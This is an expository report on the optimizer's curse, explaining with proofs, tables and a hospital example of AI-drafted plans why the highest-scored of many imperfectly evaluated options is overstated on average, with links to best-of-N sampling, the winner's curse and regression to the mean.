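# The optimizer's curse when choosing among many evaluated plans

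## Estimates, true values and errors

The optimizer's curse is a statistical effect that occurs when someone scores several options imperfectly and picks the one with the highest score. On average, that score is higher than the option's true value, even if nobody has slanted the scores. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the effect in a 2006 article in *Management Science*. It is closely related to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize most. The statistician Andrew Gelman published on the same problem a year after Smith and Winkler, without knowing their work. His article *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that the curse does not lie in making bad decisions. Picking the option that looks best can be sensible, but it is a mistake to take its score at face value.

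Suppose a hospital wants to shorten the wait in its emergency department, and an AI system drafts 100 plans. One puts a doctor at the front desk, another changes when blood samples go to the laboratory, and another rearranges the night shifts. Each plan gets a score, in minutes of waiting saved per patient. The hospital's director sees only the plan with the highest score, 22 minutes, and has to approve it or turn it down.

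The hospital and its figures are invented, but the arrangement is not. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) is a system of AI agents that proposes scientific hypotheses and ranks them in what the company calls an "idea tournament", a long series of pairwise comparisons and simulated debates. It can explore thousands of research directions, and at the end it gives a scientist one research proposal to review. (It also rewrites and combines the top-ranked ideas along the way, which the hospital's system does not do.)

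### True value, estimate and error

Each of the 100 plans is a candidate, and its true value, written μ, is the expected value the hospital would calculate if it had unlimited time, money and computing power to analyse the plan. This is Smith and Winkler's definition, which Ben-Haim (2019) reprints in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* along with their first examples. Smith and Winkler have in mind a company that pays consultants $50,000 for a study when finding the true value might cost millions.

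"Expected value" here means the average over everything that might happen, with more likely outcomes counting for more. Suppose a plan saves 15 minutes in an ordinary year and 3 minutes in a year with a bad flu season, and one year in four is bad. Its true value is three quarters of 15 plus one quarter of 3, or 12 minutes, although it never saves exactly 12 minutes in any single year. Because outcomes differ from the true value, even a director with a perfect analysis would be pleasantly surprised in some years and disappointed in others. Smith and Winkler deal with this by averaging over many decisions, so that luck in the outcomes cancels and only the gap between the estimates and the true values remains.

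In a footnote, Smith and Winkler report an objection to the word "true" on the grounds that a value of this kind depends on what the decision maker knows and so is partly subjective. They keep the word because other decision analysts already used it. The choice of word makes little difference to the mathematics, because the argument only needs a fixed value for a less thorough analysis to estimate.

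The result of that cheaper analysis is the estimate, or score, written V. The error is the estimate minus the true value, V − μ. If a plan worth 12 minutes gets a score of 18, the error is +6. A positive error means the score was too optimistic. The director knows V but never learns μ, and so never learns the error. Smith and Winkler use the opposite sign. Their "postdecision surprise" is the outcome minus the estimate, so it is negative when the outcome is worse than forecast.

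### Random error and bias

Now let five analysts, working separately, score the same plan, whose true value is 12 minutes. Their scores are 6, 10, 12, 14 and 18. The errors are −6, −2, 0, +2 and +6, and these average zero. Only one analyst got it right, and two were off by half the true value. Even so, the method is unbiased, because it does not lean in either direction. (Strictly, the average has to be zero over endlessly many repetitions, and the five analysts stand in for those.)

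Now suppose all five used a spreadsheet whose faulty formula adds 5 minutes to every result. The scores become 11, 15, 17, 19 and 23, with a mean of 17. The scatter is unchanged, but the method now has a bias, or systematic error, of 5 minutes.

Medical measurement uses the same distinction between random error and bias. *Metrology part 1* (Squara, Scheeren and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a patient whose blood flow is steady at 5 litres a minute. If a device gives 20 readings that vary between 4.7 and 5.3, it has random error. If its readings average 6.0, it has a bias of 1 litre a minute, however closely they agree with one another. Averaging more readings reduces the random error but not the bias, which can be subtracted from the result if it is known.

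Smith and Winkler call an estimate unbiased if its errors average zero for any given true value, and not just across all the plans together. If the plans are worth 10 minutes on average and an analyst gives every plan a score of 10, the errors average zero across all the plans. The estimates are still biased, because good plans score too low and poor ones too high.

The other restriction is that the scores are unbiased only before anyone has used them to choose. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, study AI systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it does better on a small set of test questions. They write that a new version's measured gain is unbiased on a fresh set of questions. Once a version has been chosen for its score on those questions, that score is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. In the example of the five analysts,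 a hospital that kept only the highest score would record 18 for a plan worth 12, even though no analyst was biased.

### Spread, the bell curve and errors that move together

The typical size of the errors matters as much as whether they average zero. The usual measure is the standard deviation. For the five analysts, the squared errors are 36, 4, 0, 4 and 36. Their average, 16, is the variance, and its square root, 4 minutes, is the standard deviation. Roughly speaking, this means that a miss of about 4 minutes is ordinary and a miss of 12 would be very unusual.

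How unusual an error of a given size is depends on the shape of the distribution. Most of the theory assumes a normal distribution, a symmetrical bell curve fully described by its mean and standard deviation. About 68% of draws from it fall within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. If the errors in the hospital's scores are normal with a standard deviation of 4, a plan worth 12 minutes will score between 8 and 16 about two times in three, and above 20 only about once in 44. Because the AI system has drafted 100 plans, some of them are likely to have errors that large. A normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is called standard normal. It is a common reference because anyone with a result for it can multiply by 4 to get the answer in the hospital's minutes.

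The bell curve is a convenient assumption, but real quantities do not always follow it. Hu and Tang measured the true effect of each rewritten instruction on an AI system's performance. The distribution had a long tail on the bad side because a few rewrites were catastrophic.

Errors can also be correlated. Correlation measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1 they rise and fall in exact proportion, and at −1 one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. Independent quantities, where knowing one doesn't help you predict the other, have a correlation of 0. In Smith and Winkler's example, an oil company compares several ways to develop one field. Every estimate depends on the same guess about how much oil is in the ground, so if that guess is too high, all the estimates are too high. In the hospital, the scores of all 100 plans might depend on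 one forecast of how many patients will arrive next winter.

A shared error is the part of the error that several estimates have in common. Its effect depends on whether it is shared across candidates or across evaluators. An error shared across candidates, like the one from the patient forecast, raises or lowers the whole list, and if it moves every score by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. An error shared across evaluators reduces the value of a second opinion. If two reviewers have both read the same mistaken study about front-desk doctors, they will both overrate the front-desk plan, and the second review will add much less than the director would suppose.

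### What to expect before reading a plan

Other hospitals have also tried to cut waiting times. Suppose their projects saved 10 minutes on average, and the true savings had a standard deviation of 3 minutes. The director can use this distribution as the prior, which is the distribution of true values expected before anyone looks at a particular plan. The prior doesn't measure how accurate the scoring is.

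The 100 scores will be more spread out than the 100 true values, because each score is a true value plus an error. If the two are independent, the variance of the scores is the true values' 9 plus the errors' 16, or 25, so their standard deviation is 5. If both are normally distributed, as before, about one plan in 100 should score as high as the winner's 22 minutes. But a true value of 22 would be four of the prior's standard deviations above the mean of 10, and the chance that even one of the 100 plans has a true value that high is about 3 in 1,000. A director who knew the prior would therefore want to move the 22 some way back toward 10 before budgeting on it, which is the idea behind shrinkage, the best-known correction.

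The word "unbiased" is easy to misunderstand. Although hospital plans worth 12 minutes score 12 on average, those that score 22 are worth much less than 22 on average.

A prior can sometimes be estimated from data. Hu and Tang, who studied AI systems that repeatedly rewrite themselves, estimated theirs from a separate pilot in which they also scored every candidate on a large set of questions not used for selection. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, most further rewrites reduced accuracy, and the average change ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 percentage points depending on the set-up. In that setting, it is sensible to expect that a new candidate will lower accuracy, slightly or by a lot, until its score is known. Few hospitals could run such a pilot on plans for an emergency department.

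### Best-of-N, and who or what does the scoring

Engineers call the hospital's procedure best-of-N, with N here equal to 100. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes it for language models. The model independently generates N answers to the same prompt. A scoring model, usually called a reward model, gives each answer a score, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. The method needs no extra training and works with almost any model, which explains much of its appeal. A larger N takes more computing and brings a higher top score, though each additional answer adds less than the one before.

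This report is about the drawback of drawing more answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that drawing more raises the chance of getting a strong one, but may also make it easier to find one that scores well only because of a flaw in the reward model.

A reward model is one of three sources of a plan's score. The oldest source is formal analysis, the kind Smith and Winkler wrote about, in which a consultant evaluates plans using forecasts, probabilities and a spreadsheet. Its errors come from wrong inputs and omitted considerations, and candidate plans often share errors because they share inputs.

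A scoring model is far cheaper, so it can handle thousands of candidates. Developers may train it to predict which answers people prefer, or to judge whether a piece of mathematics or code is correct. Its error differs from plan to plan in ways that nobody can predict from the plans' true values. This variation causes the optimizer's curse even if the model returns exactly the same number each time it scores the same plan, and so appears to have no random error. Running the same model again on the winner will not reveal the error.

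The score can also come from a human reviewer, but these scores are noisy too. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced AI safety researchers rate research proposals written by an AI model, which is close to the director's task. They kept only pairs of proposals where a researcher had rated one at least two points above the other on a five-point scale and felt strongly confident after discussion with a colleague. Even on those 92 fairly clear cases, they estimate that other researchers would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The best AI model they tested agreed with it 60% of the time.

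Some of the disagreement was over how well a technique would work, and some arose because one person had misread a proposal. The models' errors looked partly systematic. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question put to it. Agreement is only a proxy for accuracy, because nobody knows the true value of these proposals, and reviewers who share an error will agree and still be wrong.

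This raises two questions for the director with the 22-minute plan. The first is how fast the overstatement, the average gap between the winner's score and its true value, grows as the AI system drafts more candidates. The second is whether the known corrections still suit a person reviewing a plan that an AI system both wrote and selected, since statisticians and decision analysts developed them for options that people had drawn up and studied.

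## Why the option with the highest estimate disappoints

A plan can get a high score because it is good or because the error in its score happens to be positive, and picking the highest score favours both. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two plans, each worth 12 minutes, and its scoring method independently gives each plan either 8 or 16 with equal probability. A quarter of the time, both plans score 8. The rest of the time, at least one scores 16, and the hospital picks a plan with that score. The winning score therefore averages 14, although both plans are worth 12 and neither plan's score is biased. Smith and Winkler give a similar example, which Ben-Haim reprints.

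### The theorem and its proof

According to a theorem in Smith and Winkler's article *The optimizer's curse*, if the estimates are unbiased for any given set of true values and the decision maker picks the candidate with the highest estimate, that candidate's true value will on average be no higher than its estimate. This holds for any number of candidates, whatever their true values, and the errors need not be normal, independent or equal in size.

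The proof, which Ben-Haim sets out in a few lines, compares two candidates. Call the one with the highest estimate the winner, and write its estimate V(w) and its true value μ(w). Call the one with the highest true value the best, and write V(b) and μ(b). They may turn out to be the same candidate. Whatever the scores are,

V(w) − μ(w) ≥ V(w) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b).

The first step holds because the best candidate is worth at least as much as the winner, so subtracting the best candidate's value instead of the winner's leaves the same or less. The second holds because the winner's score is at least as high as the best candidate's. The right side is the error in the best candidate's score, which averages zero over all the errors the scoring might have produced, because the estimates are unbiased. The left side is never smaller than the right, so its average must be zero or more.

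Suppose the best plan is worth 12 minutes but has an estimate of 11, while a plan worth 10 minutes has an estimate of 15 and is chosen. The three expressions are then 15 − 10 = 5, 15 − 12 = 3 and 11 − 12 = −1.

Although every plan's score is unbiased, the winner's error does not average zero, because the errors help determine which plan wins, even though the true values alone determine which plan is best. A commenter on Gelman's *The optimizer's curse* at first thought this result broke a basic rule of probability about averaging averages, but then saw that the choice is itself random because it depends on the estimates.

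The overstatement is zero only if the best plan always gets the top score. If several plans tie for best, they must all share the top score every time. This happens when the scores are perfect, when the only error moves every score by the same amount, or when the plans are so far apart in value that no possible error could reorder them. Normal errors have no upper limit, so when they are independent, the overstatement is always above zero, though it can be tiny.

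There is no overstatement when there is only one candidate and no decision to make about it, provided the analyst made no choices inside the plan. Suppose a plan says that in a bad flu season the hospital will either open a second waiting room or call in extra nurses. An analyst who estimates the value of both, keeps the higher figure and adds it to the plan's total has already made a choice that favors overestimates. Gelman describes this using a decision tree, a diagram of successive choices and chance events. Choosing the branch with the higher estimate at each decision and then averaging the chosen estimates overstates the value of the whole tree.

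### Three options, equal and unequal

Smith and Winkler's first worked case has three options with the same true value and independent normal errors of the same size. The overstatement is 0.85 standard deviations of the error. If three hospital plans are each worth 12 minutes and the errors have a standard deviation of 4, the top score averages about 15.4. Each score has an even chance of falling below 12, so all three do so only one time in eight. The other seven times, the winning score is too high. (The exact average for three standard normal draws is 3 divided by twice the square root of π, or 0.846.)

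Equal true values are, in Smith and Winkler's words, "in a sense, the worst possible case", because even perfect estimates would be the same for every option. Smith and Winkler then space the three true values evenly. As the gap between them widens, the best option has the highest estimate more often, and the overstatement shrinks because that option's estimate is unbiased.

The 2006 article exaggerated how quickly the overstatement shrinks as the gap widens. After Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants pointed out an error, Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction that traced the wrong figures to a fault in their simulation. At a gap of one standard deviation, the overstatement is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally printed. Ben-Haim's 2019 lecture notes still reproduce the wrong figures.

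The hospital's errors have a standard deviation of 4 minutes, so three plans spaced one standard deviation apart could be worth 8, 12 and 16 minutes. Even though the best of these plans is worth twice as much as the worst, the winning score is still too high by 2.2 minutes on average.

### Overstatement, wrong choices and lost value

The winner's score is 2.2 minutes higher than the winner's own true value. This does not imply that the hospital picks the wrong plan, or that it loses 2.2 minutes by doing so. The chance of a wrong choice is how often some other plan is truly better than the winner. The value lost is the average difference between the true value of the best plan and that of the winner.

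The table gives all three for Smith and Winkler's evenly spaced options. All values except the percentages are in standard deviations of the error. The percentages are derived from the chances of a correct choice that Smith and Winkler report, and the last column is calculated from the same assumptions.

| Gap between options | Overstatement printed in 2006 | Corrected overstatement | Chance of a wrong choice | Value lost |
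|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 67% | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 27% | 0.32 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 8% | 0.16 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 2% | 0.05 |

When the options are equal, the overstatement is largest, but no value is lost. The 67% in that row arises only because Smith and Winkler count one of three identical options as the correct one. At a gap of 3.0, a wrong choice loses a lot of value but is very rare, so the average loss is small. The average loss is greatest at intermediate gaps, where the options differ enough to matter and the errors are still large enough to reorder them.

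The proof also shows that, on average, the overstatement equals the value lost plus the margin by which the winner's score exceeds the best plan's score. For the plans worth 8, 12 and 16 minutes, the overstatement of 2.2 minutes is 1.3 minutes of lost value plus a margin of 0.9. So with unbiased estimates, the average value lost cannot exceed the average overstatement, and it may be much smaller.

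Correcting the forecast doesn't necessarily improve the choice. If the hospital subtracted 2.2 minutes from every score, the winning plan's score would be right on average, but the ranking would stay the same, so the hospital would still lose 1.3 minutes per decision.

### Why the top-scored option can still be the best pick

Suppose the same method gives one plan a score of 22 minutes and another 19, and we know nothing else that distinguishes them. Any reason to doubt the 22 is also a reason to doubt the 19. A sensible director would lower both estimates, the 22 by more than the 19, but would have no reason to reverse their order.

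Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, proves that the highest estimate tends to be too high when a manager chooses among new policies. The policies' true values come from one distribution and the errors in their estimates from another. Both distributions are symmetrical and either single-peaked or flat. A policy's expected true value then rises with its estimate, so the policy with the highest estimate is still the best one to pick. If its estimate is above the average true value of all the policies, its expected true value lies between that average and the estimate.

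The argument depends on the estimates being equally reliable. If the 22 came from a quick guess and the 19 from a careful study, the plan that scored 19 could well be the better choice.

It also fails when one option's value is known, which is the case that most interests Rasmusen. A manager knows that the present policy is worth 100. New policies are worth 90 on average, with a standard deviation of 15, and the errors in their estimates also have a standard deviation of 15. Because the true values and the errors are equally spread out, a new policy's expected value lies halfway between 90 and its estimate. A policy estimated at 105 is therefore worth only 97.5 on average, and the manager should reject it. Switching breaks even only when the estimate reaches 110. If the present policy's value were also an estimate of the same kind, a new policy would only need a higher estimate than the present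 one.

The hospital's director can choose among the 100 plans without correcting their scores if the scores are equally reliable. But the director does need to correct the winning plan's score to decide whether that plan is better than the way the emergency department already works.

### The idea before Smith and Winkler

The observation predates the name "optimizer's curse" by several decades. In 1974, Keith Brown published a two-page note on it in the *Journal of Finance*, focusing on investment projects inside a firm. As Thaler (1988) summarises the argument in *The Winner's Curse*, if a firm considers many projects and carries out only a few, their net revenues will tend to fall short of the projections, even if the projections for the whole set were unbiased. According to Rasmusen, Smidt made a similar point in 1979, and Miller used examples to argue that managers should therefore hold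 new projects to a stricter standard.

J. Richard Harrison and James March generalised the idea in 1984 in *Administrative Science Quarterly*, showing that decision makers will regularly find outcomes worse than expected if uncertainty is great or there are many alternatives. Smith and Winkler took the term "postdecision surprise" from them. Thaler applies their finding to a university department hiring an assistant professor. The more people the department interviews, the better its eventual choice will be, but the more likely that person is to fall short of the department's expectations.

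Smith and Winkler added a general theorem, an estimate of how large the effect can be and a Bayesian correction. They also gave the effect a memorable name, which may have helped their work get noticed. "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", the paper by Gelman and two colleagues, was cited three times in nearly 20 years, by Gelman's count.

### The winner's curse in auctions

A 1971 paper by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, had covered the subject even before Brown's note. It describes companies bidding for drilling rights that are worth the same to all of them. Each company relies on its own experts' estimate of the oil in the ground. The companies with the highest estimates tend to bid the most, so the winner has probably overestimated.

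Thaler distinguishes two versions of the winner's curse. In one, the winning bid exceeds the value of the rights being auctioned, so the winner loses money. In the milder one, the rights are worth less than the winner's experts estimated, so the winner is disappointed but may still make a profit. The milder version has the same structure as the optimizer's curse, except that the estimates come from rival companies rather than from one analyst comparing several plans.

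The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse differ in what a rational person can do about them. A bidder's estimate affects the price it pays, and its best bid depends on what its rivals do. If it has more rivals, it has reason to bid higher to have a chance of winning, but also reason to bid lower because the winner among many bidders has probably overestimated by more. Thaler notes that the winner's curse cannot occur if every bidder is rational, because each would allow for the overestimate that winning implies. The hospital has no rivals, and its costs do not depend on the score. Its director can avoid disappointment by expecting less, but the winning plan's raw score will still be too high on average.

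The highest estimate can be too high even when the estimates are too low on average. In an experiment that Thaler reports, Max Bazerman and William Samuelson held 48 auctions in which business students bid on jars of coins and other small objects. Each jar was worth $8. The students' guesses averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01, so the winners lost about $2 on average.

The evidence from real auctions is less clear. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen calculated that companies lost an average of $192,128 per lease on 1,223 oil and gas leases they bought in the Gulf of Mexico between 1954 and 1969. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau examined the same sales with a lower discount rate and different price assumptions, and found that the companies made profits. Even so, they calculated that 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by bidding less. Both studies are compatible with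 the milder version of the curse.

### Regression to the mean and optimism bias

Regression to the mean is the tendency for a less extreme measurement to follow an extreme one. If the hospital had a second team score all the plans that got 22, with independent errors, most of the new scores would be lower. As Rasmusen explains, positive errors are more common among high scores, and a second measurement does not repeat them. The new scores would fall only part of the way back to the average, because some of those plans really are good.

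The optimizer's curse is closely related to regression to the mean, but it is a narrower claim about the chosen option. Regression works in both directions, so the plans with the lowest scores are probably better than estimated. The hospital never discovers this because it doesn't carry out those plans. Regression also describes a whole population of true values and errors, while Smith and Winkler's theorem holds for any fixed set of true values, even for just two plans.

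Optimism bias is an error in the estimates before anyone chooses among them. Planners who want a project approved may overestimate its benefits or understate its costs. Optimism bias and selecting the highest estimate can both lead to records in which results fall short of forecasts. Rasmusen cites a 1987 survey in which 80% of financial officers at large American companies thought that revenue forecasts for proposed projects were too high. When asked why, 37% said they believed the overstatement was intentional and 36% blamed inexperience. Selection could have caused some of the overstatement they had noticed.

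Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues showed that large infrastructure projects, such as roads and railways, cost more and deliver less than forecast. They argued that project promoters must be misrepresenting the figures, since honest errors would scatter around zero. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, reply that honest errors scatter around zero across all proposals but are optimistic on average among the projects governments choose to build. They say there is substantial evidence of deception, but that a pattern of disappointing results cannot establish it.

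One study tested the size of the effect on 461 proposed Swedish transport investments. It treated the official costs and benefits as the true ones, added random errors, and picked the 100 projects with the highest estimated ratio of benefits to costs. Plausible errors produced large cost overruns and benefit shortfalls among the chosen projects, but their true benefit-cost ratio fell only slowly as the errors grew. In these simulations, estimates could be greatly overstated with a fairly small loss of value. Because the official figures stood in for the truth, the study shows that selection could produce overruns of this kind, but not how much of the real overruns it explains.

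Data on rejected projects would help separate the two causes, because optimism bias should inflate their forecasts too. But nobody builds rejected projects, so their true costs and benefits remain unknown.

### When an option only has to pass a threshold

An option can disappoint even if it has no competitors. Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer’s Curse*, gives this name to the overvaluation that occurs when someone accepts an uncertain option because its estimate exceeds a threshold. (A satisficer is a person who accepts whatever is good enough, without searching for the best.)

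Suppose the AI system drafts a single plan, which is worth 12 minutes. Its score has a normal error with a standard deviation of 4, and the director will approve the plan if it scores at least 14. This happens about 31% of the time, and when it does, the score averages 16.6. The director then expects 4.6 minutes more than the plan will deliver. Scores below 14 average about 10 and would balance the high ones, but the director rejects the plan in those cases, so the hospital never compares the low scores with a result.

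Eliasson and Fosgerau show that raising the threshold, a natural reaction to repeated disappointment, makes the overstatement worse, although it also raises the average true value of the approved plans. Suppose the system submits one plan at a time, half of its plans are worth 8 minutes and half 16, and the errors are as before. With a threshold of 14, the approved plans score 17.8 on average and are worth 15.3, compared with an average worth of 12 for all submitted plans. With a threshold of 18, they score 20.5 and are worth 15.8. The higher threshold yields slightly better plans but nearly doubles the average shortfall, from 2.5 minutes to 4.7.

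Marks considers the satisficer's curse the most general of the three. Competition can be seen as a kind of threshold, since a plan has to beat the best rival's score to win. When the hospital's system drafts 100 plans, each has to beat the highest of the other 99 scores.

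## How the overstatement grows with the number of candidates

The highest score stays below a given level only if every score does, and this becomes less likely with each plan the AI system adds. Suppose the hospital's 100 plans are each worth 12 minutes and their scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 4 minutes. Each plan has about a 97.7% chance of scoring below 20, so the chance that all 100 do is 0.977^100, or about 10%. The top score is therefore above 20 about 90% of the time.

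### The distribution of the highest score

Ben-Haim writes this out as a general rule. If F(v) is the chance that one score is v or less, and the N scores are independent and have the same distribution, then the chance that the highest is v or less is

G(v) = F(v)^N.

Differentiating gives the density of the highest score,

g(v) = N F(v)^(N−1) f(v),

where f is the density of a single score. The factor N is there because any of the N scores could be the highest, and F(v)^(N−1) is the chance that all the others fall below it. Together they reshape the bell curve. Their product is close to zero for low scores and close to N for very high ones. With the hospital's 100 equal plans it passes 1 at a score of 18.8. Scores below 18.8 are rarer among winners than among plans in general, and scores above it are more common, by a factor of up to 100.

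The expected maximum, κ_N, is the mean of this distribution when the single scores are standard normal:

κ_N = ∫ x N Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x) dx.

Here φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The essayist Gwern notes that the integral has no exact general formula, so people evaluate it numerically. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives the corresponding integral for any rank. If N candidates have equal true values and their errors have standard deviation e, the overstatement is e times κ_N.

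| Candidates (N) | κ_N | √(2 ln N) | Excess of √(2 ln N) over κ_N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 109% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 | 75% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 39% |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.61 | 28% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 15% |

Going from 10 candidates to 100 adds 0.97 to the overstatement, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.73. The growth slows but never stops, because normal errors have no upper limit.

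The third column is a popular approximation. The chance that a standard normal draw exceeds a large number x falls roughly like e^(−x²/2), so N draws should include about one above x when N times e^(−x²/2) equals 1. Solving for x gives √(2 ln N). This is too high because the chance is closer to e^(−x²/2) divided by 2.5x. For N = 100, the approximation puts the top draw at 3.03, but a draw that high occurs about once in 800 tries. Hu and Tang warn against using it for small groups. With 4 candidates it gives 1.67, but the right figure is 1.03. Even at a million candidates it is about 8% too high. A better approximation, (0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)⁴, comes from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, a journal article on the extremes of normal samples. The formula works for 2 to 100 million candidates.

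If 100 plans are each worth 12 minutes, the top score averages 12 + 4 × 2.51, or about 22 minutes, which is also the score of the plan on the director's desk. By a formula in the same article, the highest of 100 draws has a standard deviation of only 0.43, or 1.7 minutes in the hospital, so the director should expect a winning score close to 22 even when every plan is worth 12.

A wide spread of scores wouldn't prove that the plans differ, either. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, lists the average gap between the highest and lowest of N draws, which by symmetry is twice κ_N. For 100 draws the gap is about 5 standard deviations, so the hospital's scores would typically range from about 2 to about 22 minutes even if all the plans were equally good.

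### When the plans differ in value

When plans differ in true value, a high score partly reflects a better plan. Let the true values be normal with standard deviation s and the errors normal with standard deviation e, all independent. The scores then have standard deviation t = √(s² + e²), so the winner's score averages t κ_N above the mean, where κ_N is the expected maximum of N independent standard normal draws.

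To see how much of that lead is real, measure both μ and V from their common mean, and consider the difference D = μ − (s²/t²)V. Its covariance with V is s² − (s²/t²)t², which is zero. For normal quantities, zero covariance means independence. Picking the plan with the highest V therefore does nothing to D, which still averages zero. So the winner's true value must average s²/t² times its score's lead, and the lead splits into two parts:

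average true gain = (s²/t) κ_N, and overstatement = (e²/t) κ_N.

If s and e are both 1, then t is 1.41 and the two parts are equal. With 10 candidates, the winner is truly better than the average candidate by 1.09, and its score is too high by the same amount. With 100 candidates, the real improvement and the overstatement both rise to 1.77, an increase of 63%.

Hu and Tang point out that the first part is the breeder's equation from genetics, which predicts how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring. In their experiments, the share of the lead that was real differed from the normal model's prediction by about 0.06 on average.

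For the hospital, s is 3, e is 4 and the mean true value is 10 minutes.

| Plans drafted | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | Overstatement | Average true value of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 17.7 | 12.8 | 4.9 | 14.6 |
| 100 | 22.5 | 14.5 | 8.0 | 17.5 |
| 1,000 | 26.2 | 15.8 | 10.4 | 19.7 |

On average, the overstatement grows by 16 minutes for every 9 minutes of real gain, however many plans the system drafts, because the variances of the scoring error and the plans' true values are in the ratio 16 to 9. At every N above 1, error therefore makes up 64% of the winner's average lead in score over an average plan. In this model, a longer search still gets the hospital a better plan on average, just as interviewing more applicants gets the university department a better hire, but it also leads to a bigger disappointment if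 the hospital takes the winning score at face value.

Only better scoring changes the ratio. If the hospital halved the standard deviation of its errors to 2 minutes and still drafted 100 plans, the winner would be worth 16.3 minutes on average and its score would be only 2.8 minutes too high. This is a better result than the hospital would get by drafting ten times as many plans with the old scoring.

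The fixed ratio depends on the assumptions that errors are independent of each other and of the true values, that plans are distinct, that true values have no ceiling, and that errors and true values are both normally distributed. Each assumption can fail, and the failures do not all shift the ratio in the same direction.

### Errors common to all the plans

When the errors are independent, the two plans worth 12 minutes that each score 8 or 16 have an average winning score of 14. If a common input makes both scores high or both low, the winning score is 16 half the time and 8 half the time, so it averages 12 and there is no overstatement. If instead one score is always high when the other is low, the winner always scores 16. Smith and Winkler use an example like this to show that positive correlation between the errors reduces the overstatement and negative correlation increases it. They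 expect the correlation to usually be positive.

For normal errors the reduction has a simple form. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two plans. Each error is then the sum of a part common to all the plans, with variance ρe², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − ρ)e². The common part averages zero and leaves the ranking unchanged, so only the plans' own errors compete. If the true values are equal, the overstatement is therefore

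e √(1 − ρ) κ_N.

For the 100 plans each worth 12 minutes, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors cuts the overstatement from 10.0 minutes to 7.1, and a correlation of 0.9 cuts it to 3.2. If the true values vary and the total error stays the same size, a shared error also improves the choice, because less of the error affects the ranking. With the hospital's figures and a correlation of 0.5, the winner of 100 plans is worth 15.5 minutes instead of 14.5, and its overstatement falls from 8.0 minutes to 4.9.

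When Hu and Tang had AI systems rewrite their own instructions, they measured each rewrite's gain against the same current version on the same test questions, so any luck in the current version's score affected every measured gain. The variances they report imply that 40% to 56% of the error variance was common to all the candidates. For candidates of equal true value, that would reduce the overstatement to between 66% and 77% of what it would be if the errors were independent with the same variance.

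But the common error remains, with a standard deviation of 2.8 minutes in the hospital with a correlation of 0.5. It averages out over many decisions, but in any one decision it may raise or lower all 100 scores by 3 minutes, and the director cannot detect this by comparing the plans with one another. It matters most when the director compares the winner with the department's current arrangement, whose waiting times the hospital already knows. If the forecast of next winter's patients is wrong, all 100 plans could look better than the current arrangement when none of them is.

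### Near-duplicate plans

A language model asked for 100 plans may write the same few plans many times in different words. Suppose the hospital's 100 drafts are really 10 plans, each in 10 wordings, and the scoring model gives every wording of a plan the same score. The hospital then has only 10 candidates, and the relevant figure is κ_10 = 1.54, not κ_100 = 2.51. The winner's true gain drops from 4.5 minutes to 2.8 and its overstatement drops from 8.0 to 4.9, which leaves the ratio between them unchanged. A director who corrected the winning score as if all 100 drafts were different plans would lower it too much.

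Duplicates do more harm if each wording gets its own error, as could happen if a different reviewer scored each draft. In the extreme case, all 100 drafts describe one plan worth 12 minutes. The highest score is still about 22, as in the earlier case of equal true values, even though the search has found no better plan. So the number of drafts is a poor guide to the overstatement unless the director also knows how much the plans differ and how much their errors differ.

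### True values with a ceiling

There may be a limit to how much any plan can achieve. For example, a plan to shorten hospital waits cannot save more minutes than patients now wait, and the practical limit is probably much lower. Errors in the scores are not necessarily limited in the same way.

Suppose half of all plans are worth 8 minutes and half are worth 16, and the errors in their scores are normal with a standard deviation of 4. With 10 plans, the winner's score averages 20.5 and its true value 15.7, so the overstatement is 4.8. With 100 plans, the winner is almost always one of those worth 16. Its score averages 25.0 and the overstatement is 9.0. With 1,000 plans, the winner's true value is still 16, but its score averages 28.1 and the overstatement is 12.1.

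Almost all the real benefit came from the first 10 plans, and additional drafts only made the forecast less accurate. The extra plans don't harm the patients in this example, because the hospital still carries out a plan worth 16. But they make the winning plan look better and better, though it isn't improving, which matters if the director is comparing its benefits with its costs.

### Errors with heavy tails

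The normal curve falls away very fast. Thomas and Kwa (2023) note in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* that fewer than 1% of draws at least 4 standard deviations above the mean reach 5. A very high score is therefore unlikely to come from an enormous error alone. It more likely comes from a fairly good plan that was also fairly lucky, so the winner's true value keeps rising with N.

Other distributions have heavy tails, so the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. A very high estimate then usually combines an enormous true value with an ordinary error, or an ordinary true value with an enormous error. If the errors have the heavier tail, it is usually the latter.

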